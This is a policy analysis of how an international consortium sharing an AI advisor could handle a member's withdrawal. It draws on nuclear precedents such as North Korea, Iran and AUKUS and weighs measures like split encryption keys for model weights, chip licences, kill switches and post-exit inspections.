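In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which brought it the direct talks with the United States that it had long wanted. The talks began in New York on 2 June. In a joint statement on 11 June, a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, the United States accepted principles that included assurances against the threat or use of force, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

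The dispute over inspections continued, and in spring 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that destroyed much of the evidence inspectors needed about its earlier plutonium production. The Clinton administration prepared sanctions and studied an attack on the site. In June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, where Kim Il Sung offered to freeze the nuclear programme. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October.

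| Promise in 1994 | What happened | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first new reactor was ready | About 3.5 million tonnes arrived before deliveries stopped | $400 million, mostly American money |
| Two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002 and never finished | $1.5 billion, mostly South Korean and Japanese money |
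| Liaison offices, then full diplomatic relations | Neither side opened an office | – |
| A freeze on North Korea's plutonium plants, then dismantling | The freeze lasted eight years, and North Korea dismantled nothing | – |
| Safe storage of the spent fuel rods, then removal from the country | The rods stayed at Yongbyon | – |

The United States, South Korea and Japan carried out the deal through a joint organisation, whose last shipment of oil arrived on 18 November 2002, according to Kerr.

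Critics in Washington saw the Agreed Framework as a reward for blackmail. North Korea had broken its safeguards obligations, threatened to leave the treaty, and received years of free oil and a promise of two reactors. It kept its fuel rods, plants and engineers, and American officials later concluded that it had also begun a secret enrichment programme. In the critics' view, other states learned that they could gain by threatening to leave.

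Defenders of the deal point to the plutonium that North Korea did not make. The small reactor could have produced about 48 kg during the freeze, enough for nine more weapons. The stored fuel rods, which North Korea left untouched, held enough for another five or six. The two larger reactors, if finished, would have made many times as much. The deal cost about $1.9 billion over eight years, far less than a war in Korea would have cost.

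Both readings can be right, since in Nash's model a deal leaves both sides better off than no deal. Critics and defenders disagree about what would have happened without the deal. The United States conceded more than it needed to if North Korea would have backed down under sanctions, but it did well if the alternative was war or a dozen bombs by 2002. The defenders seem to have the better case on plutonium, because inspectors monitored the freeze, while nobody can test how North Korea would have responded to sanctions.

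North Korea got only talks and a joint statement from its withdrawal notice alone. The oil and reactors came after it had unloaded 8,000 fuel rods and could credibly make bombs from them. The deal then left those rods at Yongbyon, so it rewarded North Korea for not making bombs but did little to reduce its ability to make them. A consortium that offered a departing member cheaper access to stay, but left it with a sealed copy of the model weights, might face the same demand again.

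North Korea kept bargaining after it left the treaty in 2003, while the Bush administration refused to make concessions for its return. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003) quotes a White House spokesman as saying that "we are ready to talk, and that we will not negotiate". In April North Korea told American diplomats that it might give up all its nuclear programmes. Secretary of State Colin Powell said North Korea expected "something considerable in return", according to Kerr.

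### Iran's threats without a notice

Iran has threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty many times but has never given notice. After Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, the Iranian foreign ministry said that parliament was preparing a bill to leave the treaty. Parliament instead passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Lawmakers renewed the threat in August, when Britain, France and Germany moved to restore UN sanctions. The sanctions returned in late September, but Iran stayed in the treaty.

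The threats became more frequent in 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and a memorandum of 18 June was meant to produce a final agreement within 60 days but did not. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reported that on 19 September Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran had not decided whether to leave the NPT and that its choice would depend on American behaviour. He listed Iran's conditions for ending the war: a halt to hostilities on all fronts, the release of Iranian assets held abroad and an end to the naval blockade.

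Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported a new withdrawal bill the next day, and by 4 October withdrawal was on the parliamentary agenda, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* Late that month Iran threatened to leave if American strikes resumed, according to Vesti.ru's *Иран пока не решил, выходить ли из Договора о нераспространении ядерного оружия*. Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reported that on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, which chooses Iran's supreme leader, called for a discussion of withdrawal.

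Iran was still a member of the NPT on 23 November, when its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said nobody had told the ministry of any decision to leave (TASS, *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*). Parliament does not seem to be the one making the decision. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs its national security committee, said lawmakers would urgently pass the necessary law once the state had decided (Vestnik Kavkaza, *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*).

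Iran does not appear to have won any concession with these threats. They did not prevent the return of sanctions in 2025 or the attacks of 2026, although nobody can know whether they discouraged something worse. Iran also had much stronger leverage in the Strait of Hormuz, which it offered to reopen within seven days if the United States met its conditions. Because Iran never gave notice of withdrawal, other governments never faced a deadline like the one North Korea set in 1993.

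Iranians disagree about the consequences of leaving the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, Joyner wrote in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* that leaving would remove the main legal basis for calling Iran's programme unlawful. He thought this might appeal to a government that saw few benefits in membership.

The former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian thinks leaving to build a weapon could make Iran more vulnerable to attack before it had a working deterrent, according to Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است*. In Nash's terms, he thinks Iran's outside option is worse than the lawmakers believe. His argument is strong after the attacks of 2025 and 2026, and foreign governments that agree with him will be less afraid of Iran's threat to leave.

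### How often threats bring reform

Both nuclear cases are unusual, so von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data on ordinary international organisations are a useful check. They counted 387 withdrawals across 534 organisations from 1914 to 2022, or three to four a year. They estimate in Good Authority's *good to know exiting an international organization* that in two-thirds of these cases, states withdrew because they wanted to negotiate change. Half of the states that left later returned.

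States do not carry out most of their threats to leave. The 2026 policy brief puts the share not carried out at about 90 percent, while Vabulas gave 80 percent in an interview with Khan (2025), *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book "Exit from International Organizations"*. Neither figure measures how often threats succeed, because a state may stay after getting what it wanted, changing its government or losing its nerve. Vabulas mentions that Kenya threatened to leave the International Criminal Court and remains a hostile member.

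Some threats to leave clearly worked. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, whose rates made it cheap to send small parcels from China to America. The other members agreed to let the United States charge more to deliver them, and it cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended. Britain and Japan threatened to leave the International Whaling Commission in 1959 and stayed after the commission adjusted its quotas.

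The evidence from NATO is weaker. After President Trump threatened to leave in 2018, other members sped up their plans to spend 2 percent of GDP on defence. But they had already committed to that target in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, and they had their own reasons to meet it.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that exit alone rarely produces deep change, and they call the conditions under which threats succeed "quite nuanced". The successful postal and whaling examples suggest that threats work better when members can adjust the disputed terms, in these cases a price and a quota, without changing the organisation's purpose. A consortium could probably settle a dispute about dues or the number of questions a member may ask. It would be much harder to compromise with a member that demanded a copy of the model weights.

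*Between Crisis and Revival* finds that when regional organisations change institutionally after members leave or threaten to leave, the change often strengthens them. This may be partly because the departing member was the main opponent of reform. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the American departure from the World Health Organization may have helped the remaining members agree on a pandemic treaty.

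### A small member and the host

A threat to leave gives a small state much less bargaining power than it gives a member that hosts half the data centres. The numbers in the next table are again invented, and the consortium with all its members is again worth 100.

| Member | Alone | Others without it | Member gets | Others get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state with no data centre | 1 | 98 | 1.5 | 98.5 |
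| Host of half the data centres | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Host that could keep the advisor running alone | 60 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| Host whose machines the others could disable | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

The small state could not get more than 2, however well it negotiated, because above that the others would do better without it. Its right to leave is more useful as insurance against being outvoted than as a bargaining threat.

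A small state can be hard to replace. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If losing the Netherlands cut the others' value to 70, its share would be 15.5 even if it could do almost nothing alone. Forethought lists threats that other countries could make to bring the United States into a joint project, including refusing to supply such equipment, supplying China instead, closing their markets to American AI and stopping their citizens from working on American projects. Members could presumably repeat these threats once the project had started to get better terms.

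Forethought also suggests that the other democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington. In the table's terms, they would then negotiate together for 40 instead of separately for 1.5 each. The host would gain more by making them separate offers, which is one reason a coalition might not last.

Forethought's kill switches would reduce the host's power, as the last row of the table shows. So would its encryption plan, under which two-thirds of the founding members must agree before anyone can decrypt the weights. But if the leader of each founding state can shut down the data centres, New Zealand could also threaten to stop the whole project. This threat is not very credible while New Zealand depends on the advisor, but it would be more credible if New Zealand had decided to leave anyway.

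The evidence on what would happen if the host left is mixed. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that an organisation can collapse faster when founding members leave, but seems more likely to survive when economically powerful states leave. The host of an AI consortium would probably be both a founder and an economic power. Other states are also more likely to leave after a powerful one does. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left by 2017. None of these organisations lost half of its essential machinery when a member left, so a consortium would probably be less likely to survive than they were.

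### The threat to cut off live access

The remaining members can make a threat of their own, which is to end live access at once. How much this would hurt depends on the leaver's breakout time. Suppose live access is worth 1 a month to a member, so that staying for five years is worth 60. If it leaves, its saved answers are worth 0.3 a month until its own system is ready after *T* months, and that system is then worth 0.8 a month. Before the cost of building the system, its outside option is

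*a = 0.3T + 0.8(60 − T) = 48 − 0.5T*

The breakout times estimated earlier, of 13, 19 and 50 months, give the member outside options of 41.5, 38.5 and 23 respectively. If access ended, a state that had no data centre and could build one only slowly would therefore lose about twice as much as a state that already had one.

Research on sanctions supports this reasoning. *Success of economic sanctions threats* (2021) finds that threats of sanctions work much better when the sanctions would cost the target more. A member whose hospitals used the advisor every day would have good reason to settle. The Cursor dispute also ended in a new agreement after OpenAI threatened to cut off its models, although Cursor could have used other models.

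Suspension from an international organisation is a closer parallel, because the other members take away a state's rights without permanently ending its membership. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 101 suspensions from 1939 to 2022, and almost 80 percent of the suspended countries later returned. Some may have returned without giving in, since organisations sometimes readmit countries that have not met the conditions. Economically powerful countries were less likely to face suspension. An AI consortium would find it hard to suspend its host, which might control the machines needed to enforce the suspension.

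Cutting off a wavering member's access can also push it to leave. After the Economic Community of West African States suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger over military coups, the three countries left and formed their own alliance, partly to save face. A government that lost access to the advisor could tell its voters that foreigners had switched off their hospitals' software, and might then find leaving easier than apologising.

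The threat would also lose force if the group used it often. Once the consortium had cut off one member over an unpaid bill, the other members would save more answers, keep a second system ready and train more of their own engineers. Each step would improve their outside options, so being cut off would hurt them less in the next dispute.

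## Measures that limit what a former member keeps

A consortium could also make leaving less attractive by limiting what a departing member keeps. The most dependable measures have to be in place before any member leaves, because a state that has left has little reason to cooperate.

### Splitting the key to the weights

Under Forethought's encryption plan, nobody could unlock the model weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The usual method for this is threshold secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. The consortium would encrypt the weights with a secret key and split that key, which is only a long number, rather than the enormous file.

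Suppose three members share the key 7, and any two of them should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, say 4, and uses the line

*f(x) = 7 + 4x*

The members receive *f(1)* = 11, *f(2)* = 15 and *f(3)* = 19. The key is the height of the line at *x* = 0. The members holding 11 and 15 can work out that the slope is 4, so the key is 11 − 4 = 7. A member holding only 11 can't do this, because a line through one point can have any slope. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so a single share reveals nothing about the key.

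For nine founders and a threshold of six, the computer would use a curve with five random coefficients:

*f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₅x⁵*

Any six points are enough to determine this curve, but no fewer. A founder that left would keep its share but could not use it without five others, and the remaining eight founders could still unlock their advisor. If four founders left or refused to help, the other five would be locked out. The consortium should therefore re-encrypt the weights and issue new shares after each departure.

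Splitting the key among members protects the stored file, mainly against members other than the host. The weights must be decrypted for the advisor to answer questions, because methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for a large model. Whoever controls the machines may then be able to copy the weights from the chips' memory, so a host that seized the machines while they were running might not need anyone else's share of the key.

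Tamper-resistant chips could help by decrypting the weights only inside their casing. But Aarne and Petrie warn that stealing a model might take only one compromised device. They suggest testing about one finished chip in 1,000 for tampering. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one chip from a doctored batch of 1,000, but if only one chip were doctored, they would have a 0.1 percent chance of testing it. The tests would be much better at catching a state preparing a secret training cluster than one that wanted to steal the weights.

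### Kill switches and chip licences

Forethought would give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches. Scher and colleagues mention another version in their notes, in which American and Chinese officials install switches inside each other's chip clusters, so that either country could permanently disable the other's clusters. They left this version out of the draft agreement.

A kill switch would cut off a departing host's chips and its access to the running advisor at once. It would not affect weights the host had already copied elsewhere, and the host might block the signal first. It would also put the other members at risk of losing the advisor. If each of nine leaders had a 1 percent chance per year of misusing the switch or losing control of it to hackers, the chance that somebody shut the advisor down would be 8.6 percent per year. If two leaders had to act together,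 the chance would fall to about 0.3 percent, assuming their mistakes were independent. The 1 percent figure is invented, but the comparison suggests that no leader should be able to use the switch alone.

A licence avoids the problem of a blocked signal, because the chip stops working unless it receives permission to continue. Scher and colleagues mention chips that would need continuing approval from several countries. Aarne and Petrie describe a more detailed scheme, in which a group of major states would sign each update to the chips' built-in software, and each update would expire after perhaps three months, according to a clock on the chip. If licences for individual chips expired on the same schedule, a former member would have at most three months of computing left, which is less than the five months it took to train a new advisor on a million chips in the earlier example.

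Choosing how many states must sign is difficult. If all must sign, any one of them could lock everyone's chips by refusing, and demand concessions. Aarne and Petrie are particularly concerned about a state that has secretly learned to bypass the locks on its own chips, because it could then refuse to sign for its rivals. If one signature is enough, an ally of the departing state could quietly keep that state's chips running.

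Voting shares would also determine who could block a licence. If a licence needs *k* of *n* votes, a state can block it alone with *n − k + 1* votes. (Aarne and Petrie give *n − k*, which is one too few.) Forethought does not propose licences, but if its project adopted them with a two-thirds rule, the United States, with 52 percent of the votes, could lock any other member's chips alone by refusing to sign. The other eight founders together have 15 percent, so they could not lock the American chips even if they all refused.

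Licences also work only on chips built with the lock, so they do not cover chips that states already own. A state with its own chip industry could leave gradually by making chips without the lock, although Aarne and Petrie note that no country has a complete domestic supply chain for the best chips. Licences would help if a member reported chips lost but had moved them to a secret site, because those chips would stop working too. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that a locked chip could still run small jobs or approved models, which would keep some hospital software working. They expect this to be very difficult to build into early versions.

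A simpler option in Scher and colleagues' notes is to put the most important infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew. This needs no special chips, but it gives the host country bargaining power. A small host would face heavy pressure from a departing great power, and might one day want to withdraw too. Spreading the infrastructure over several countries would reduce both risks, at some extra cost.

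### Reading rooms, deletion and things never shared

Locking the chips or the weights does not affect the answers a former member has already saved. The consortium could instead limit how many answers a member can save. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Cooperation related to Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2024) contains useful rules for handling sensitive information. It is the text of an agreement under AUKUS, a security partnership through which the United States and Britain are helping Australia to acquire nuclear-powered submarines.

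Each country identifies the places where it may use classified information about the reactors. It gives access only to people whose duties require the information, and they need separate approval on top of an ordinary security clearance. Once nobody needs a document, its holder must destroy it beyond reconstruction.

A consortium could go further and have officials read sensitive answers on a screen in a guarded room, without taking copies away. If a member had 200 officials who each asked 20 questions a day, they would have 4,000 answers to read. At ten minutes per answer, that would take about 670 hours a day, or 83 seats in use for eight hours. This is possible but expensive, and it would not work for answers that people need elsewhere, such as drawings a factory needs to build a turbine. Guarded rooms would suit a small number of answers, such as those on weapons or military strategy,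 though officials would still remember the gist.

The consortium could store answers to ordinary questions centrally and delete them after 90 days. A member receiving a million answers a year would then have about 250,000 at any time, compared with three million after three years without deletion. That is still nearly a third as many samples as DeepSeek used to train its smaller models. Deletion also depends on ministries not making their own copies, which they would have legitimate reasons to do because courts and auditors may later ask why an official followed a piece of advice.

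It is safer not to share the most sensitive knowledge at all. The AUKUS agreement forbids the parties to exchange important information about how to enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or produce heavy water. Australia is to receive its submarines' reactor fuel inside complete, welded power units, and it promises not to enrich uranium or make fuel for the submarines. Its navy could run the reactors for decades without learning how to make the fuel.

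A consortium could similarly let its members use the advisor but keep the training methods within a small central team. A member that left would then have to work out those methods itself, which may be the slowest step in rebuilding the advisor. This restriction would also disappoint members that had joined partly to learn the methods.

### Rights of return

A right of return lets a supplier take back what it has provided when cooperation ends. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), the US Atomic Energy Act requires nuclear cooperation agreements to let the United States demand the return of nuclear material and equipment if the other state sets off a nuclear explosive or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement. The required right also covers material, such as plutonium, that the state has produced with American equipment, but it does not cover information.

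The AUKUS agreement is one of these, as Biden's *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Agreement* (2024) confirms. It entered into force in January 2025 and runs until the end of 2075. One article gives Britain and the United States the usual right to take back material and equipment if, for example, Australia leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

If a party seriously breaches or terminates the agreement, Article XIII gives each of the others a broader right to demand the return or destruction of any information, material or equipment it supplied. This is much closer to what an AI consortium would want than the withdrawal articles of CERN or ITER are.

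Any party can terminate the agreement with a year's notice, but only the other parties then gain the right to recover what they shared. If the United States ended the agreement, it could not use this clause to recover its secrets from Australia unless Australia had breached it. The host of an AI consortium might object to a similar rule because, if it left, it would have to return the other members' secrets but could not demand its own back.

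The limits on using and sharing information also continue after termination, which removes doubt about whether a duty of secrecy survives. They cover information the recipient derives from what it was given. If a consortium's treaty used the same wording, the restrictions would cover a national model trained on saved answers, and the former member might have to destroy it.

The rule for inventions is less strict. If Australian engineers invent something using American information, Australia must assign the invention to the United States, but it keeps a free and permanent licence to use it for government purposes, even after the agreement ends. A consortium could adopt this rule for products, so that a former member could keep growing a wheat variety it had bred with the advisor's help, at least for public purposes. Combining the two rules is awkward, though, because a state might keep its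 licence for an invention and still have to destroy the drawings for it.

The AUKUS agreement sets no deadline for destroying information and provides no way to check that a state has done so. The parties can settle disputes only by talking to each other. These terms may be enough among three close allies, but they would be weak protection against a state that had left an AI consortium in anger and could easily hide a copy of its saved answers. No party has left AUKUS, so nobody has had to rely on them yet.

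Even an honest former member could return only material and documents, because an engineer who hands over her notes still knows most of what they contained. However, by the earlier estimates, recovering the chips from a former member with a large data centre would lengthen its breakout time by 6 to 37 months. If destroying the saved answers lengthened data preparation from four months to ten, it would delay breakout by four months for a former member that kept its chips, but would not delay one that was already waiting for new chips. The main benefit of destroying the answers would be to stop the state from using them in the meantime.

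### Inspections that continue after withdrawal

Most states' safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty last only while the state is a party to the treaty, so a state that leaves can also end its inspections. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, proposed that states that had broken their safeguards obligations should accept an older type of agreement, which covers particular facilities and material and continues after withdrawal.

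Goldschmidt also wanted the Security Council to adopt a binding resolution in advance, treating withdrawal by such a state as a threat to international peace. The resolution would not name any country. Governments agree on a rule more easily before they know whose ally it will affect, and an AI consortium has the same reason to settle its exit terms at the start.

The Council adopted part of this approach in Resolution 1887 on 24 September 2009. It undertook to consider any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed as a member, but it did not declare in advance that withdrawal would threaten peace. It also encouraged, but did not require, countries that export nuclear technology to insist on inspections that continue after withdrawal and on a right to take back material and equipment. US law already required both terms, and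 under AUKUS the safeguards obligations continue after the agreement ends.

Many non-aligned states have objected at the treaty's review conferences that withdrawal is a sovereign right and that nobody can add conditions to it without amending the treaty. This argument is fairly strong for states that joined decades ago on simpler terms, but weaker for a new consortium, whose members would know the conditions before they signed.

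Inspectors might have difficulty getting access. North Korea ordered inspectors out before it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a departing consortium member could do the same. If it did allow inspections, inspectors could examine any chips the consortium had supplied and check whether they were being used for a large training run. Inspections would do little to help find saved answers.

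### Attacking a former member's project

The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for protective actions that could include military strikes on a former member's AI hardware. It presents these actions as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Except in an emergency, members would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. An attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members would agree not to retaliate.

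Scher and colleagues argue that states would act in self-defence even if a treaty did not mention it, and that an explicit threat deters better than a vague one. But the promise to accept such attacks binds neither former members nor states that never joined. Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would reject stretching it to cover a computer project that might become dangerous later.

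The precedent cited for acting against a state that has left a treaty is Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea. The Security Council acted under its own powers, so this precedent supports collective sanctions much better than a strike by one or two governments. The draft's Executive Council would review each attack afterwards, but its first members would be the United States and China, which would often be judging their own attacks.

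Force could also escalate the conflict. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes, and further attacks followed. An attack on a former member's data centre could similarly leave the other members knowing less about its project. They would probably not dare to attack a former member that had nuclear weapons, so the threat of force would mostly deter weaker states.

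The draft justifies force by citing the danger superintelligence would pose to everyone. A consortium that only shared advice would have a much weaker case for bombing a state that was building a rival advisor. It would presumably have to rely on sanctions and chip controls, unless it had evidence of something far more dangerous.

### Rewards for not rebuilding

The consortium could also give a former member a reason not to use what it had kept. Forethought proposes that the consortium give non-members in good standing cheap but restricted access to its models, a share of the equity, and a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. A former member could receive similar terms as long as it opened its data centres to inspectors and did not train a large model.

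The earlier example of live access gives a rough idea of how generous the offer would have to be. In that example, full access was worth 1 a month, and leaving to build a rival system was worth 38.5 over five years to a state that needed 19 months to build it. That state would do better to accept restricted access if the access and its saved answers were together worth more than 38.5 / 60, or about 0.64 a month. For a state that needed 50 months, the threshold would be 0.38 a month. The states that could rebuild fastest would therefore need the most generous offers.

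If the offer were too generous, members would leave to take it. Suppose dues are 0.2 a month, which makes membership worth 0.8. The offer to the faster builder then has to be worth more than building alone (0.64) but less than membership (0.8). If dues rose to 0.4, membership would be worth 0.6, which is less than building alone, and no offer could both keep the state in the consortium and stop it from building once it had left.

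Restricted access would also give the former member new answers to train on, so the consortium would need to limit how many questions the former member could ask. The promise about sovereignty would be harder to rely on. Aarne and Petrie think it would be extremely difficult to verify that a state was not developing technology that could undermine another's nuclear deterrent, because inspectors might eventually have to monitor the state's whole research system. But access that the consortium could withdraw would at least give the former member something to lose, which North Korea mostly lacked.

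### The effect on who joins

A state deciding whether to join would count the exit terms as a cost. Let *B* be what it expects to gain from membership, *p* the chance that it will leave one day and *L* what the exit terms would then cost it. It joins if

*B > p × L*

If *B* is 30 and *L* is 100, a state that thinks it has a 20 percent chance of leaving will join, and one that thinks it has a 40 percent chance will not. The members might be glad to keep out a state that only wanted to collect answers and leave, but they might regret it if that state then built its own system without inspections.

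Aarne and Petrie think many important states could find locked chips unacceptable because of the danger of a secret bypass. They suggest smaller states could share a collective vote on changes to the rules. This would give them some protection from larger states but would not remove the danger of a bypass.

The other members would want kill switches and sites in third countries mainly to protect themselves against the host, which has the most to lose from accepting them. Forethought proposes giving the United States a majority of the votes because it doubts that the country would otherwise join. It is similarly doubtful that the United States would join under strict exit terms. A consortium might therefore end up with terms that barely restrict its host, even if they bind its small members tightly.

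The table compares the measures with what a former member might keep. It omits restricted access because that measure takes nothing away. The entries are inferences and assume each measure works as intended.

| Measure | Weights | Chips | Saved answers | Staff and methods | Finished products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split key | Protects the stored file | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
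| Kill switch | Stops the running copy only | Disables them | No effect | No effect | Stops any that run on those chips |
| Chip licence | Leaves a copy with fewer chips to run on | Locks new ones within months | Makes training on them harder | No effect | Stops any that need locked chips |
| Site in a third country | Keeps them out of the member's hands | Lets the host seize them | No effect | Fewer staff learn to run a site at home | No effect |
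| Guarded reading rooms | No effect | No effect | Few copies, but readers remember the gist | No effect | No effect |
| Deletion after 90 days | No effect | No effect | Smaller archive, if nobody copies it | No effect | No effect |
| Keeping methods central | No effect | No effect | No effect | Protects what most staff never learn | No effect |
| Return or destruction | Removes declared copies | Recovers them | Removes declared copies | Recovers documents, not memories | Depends on the licence |
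| Inspections after exit | May reveal that a copy is running | Show how the state uses them | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
| Protective actions | Destroy only the copies on the target | Destroy them | No effect | Little effect | No effect |
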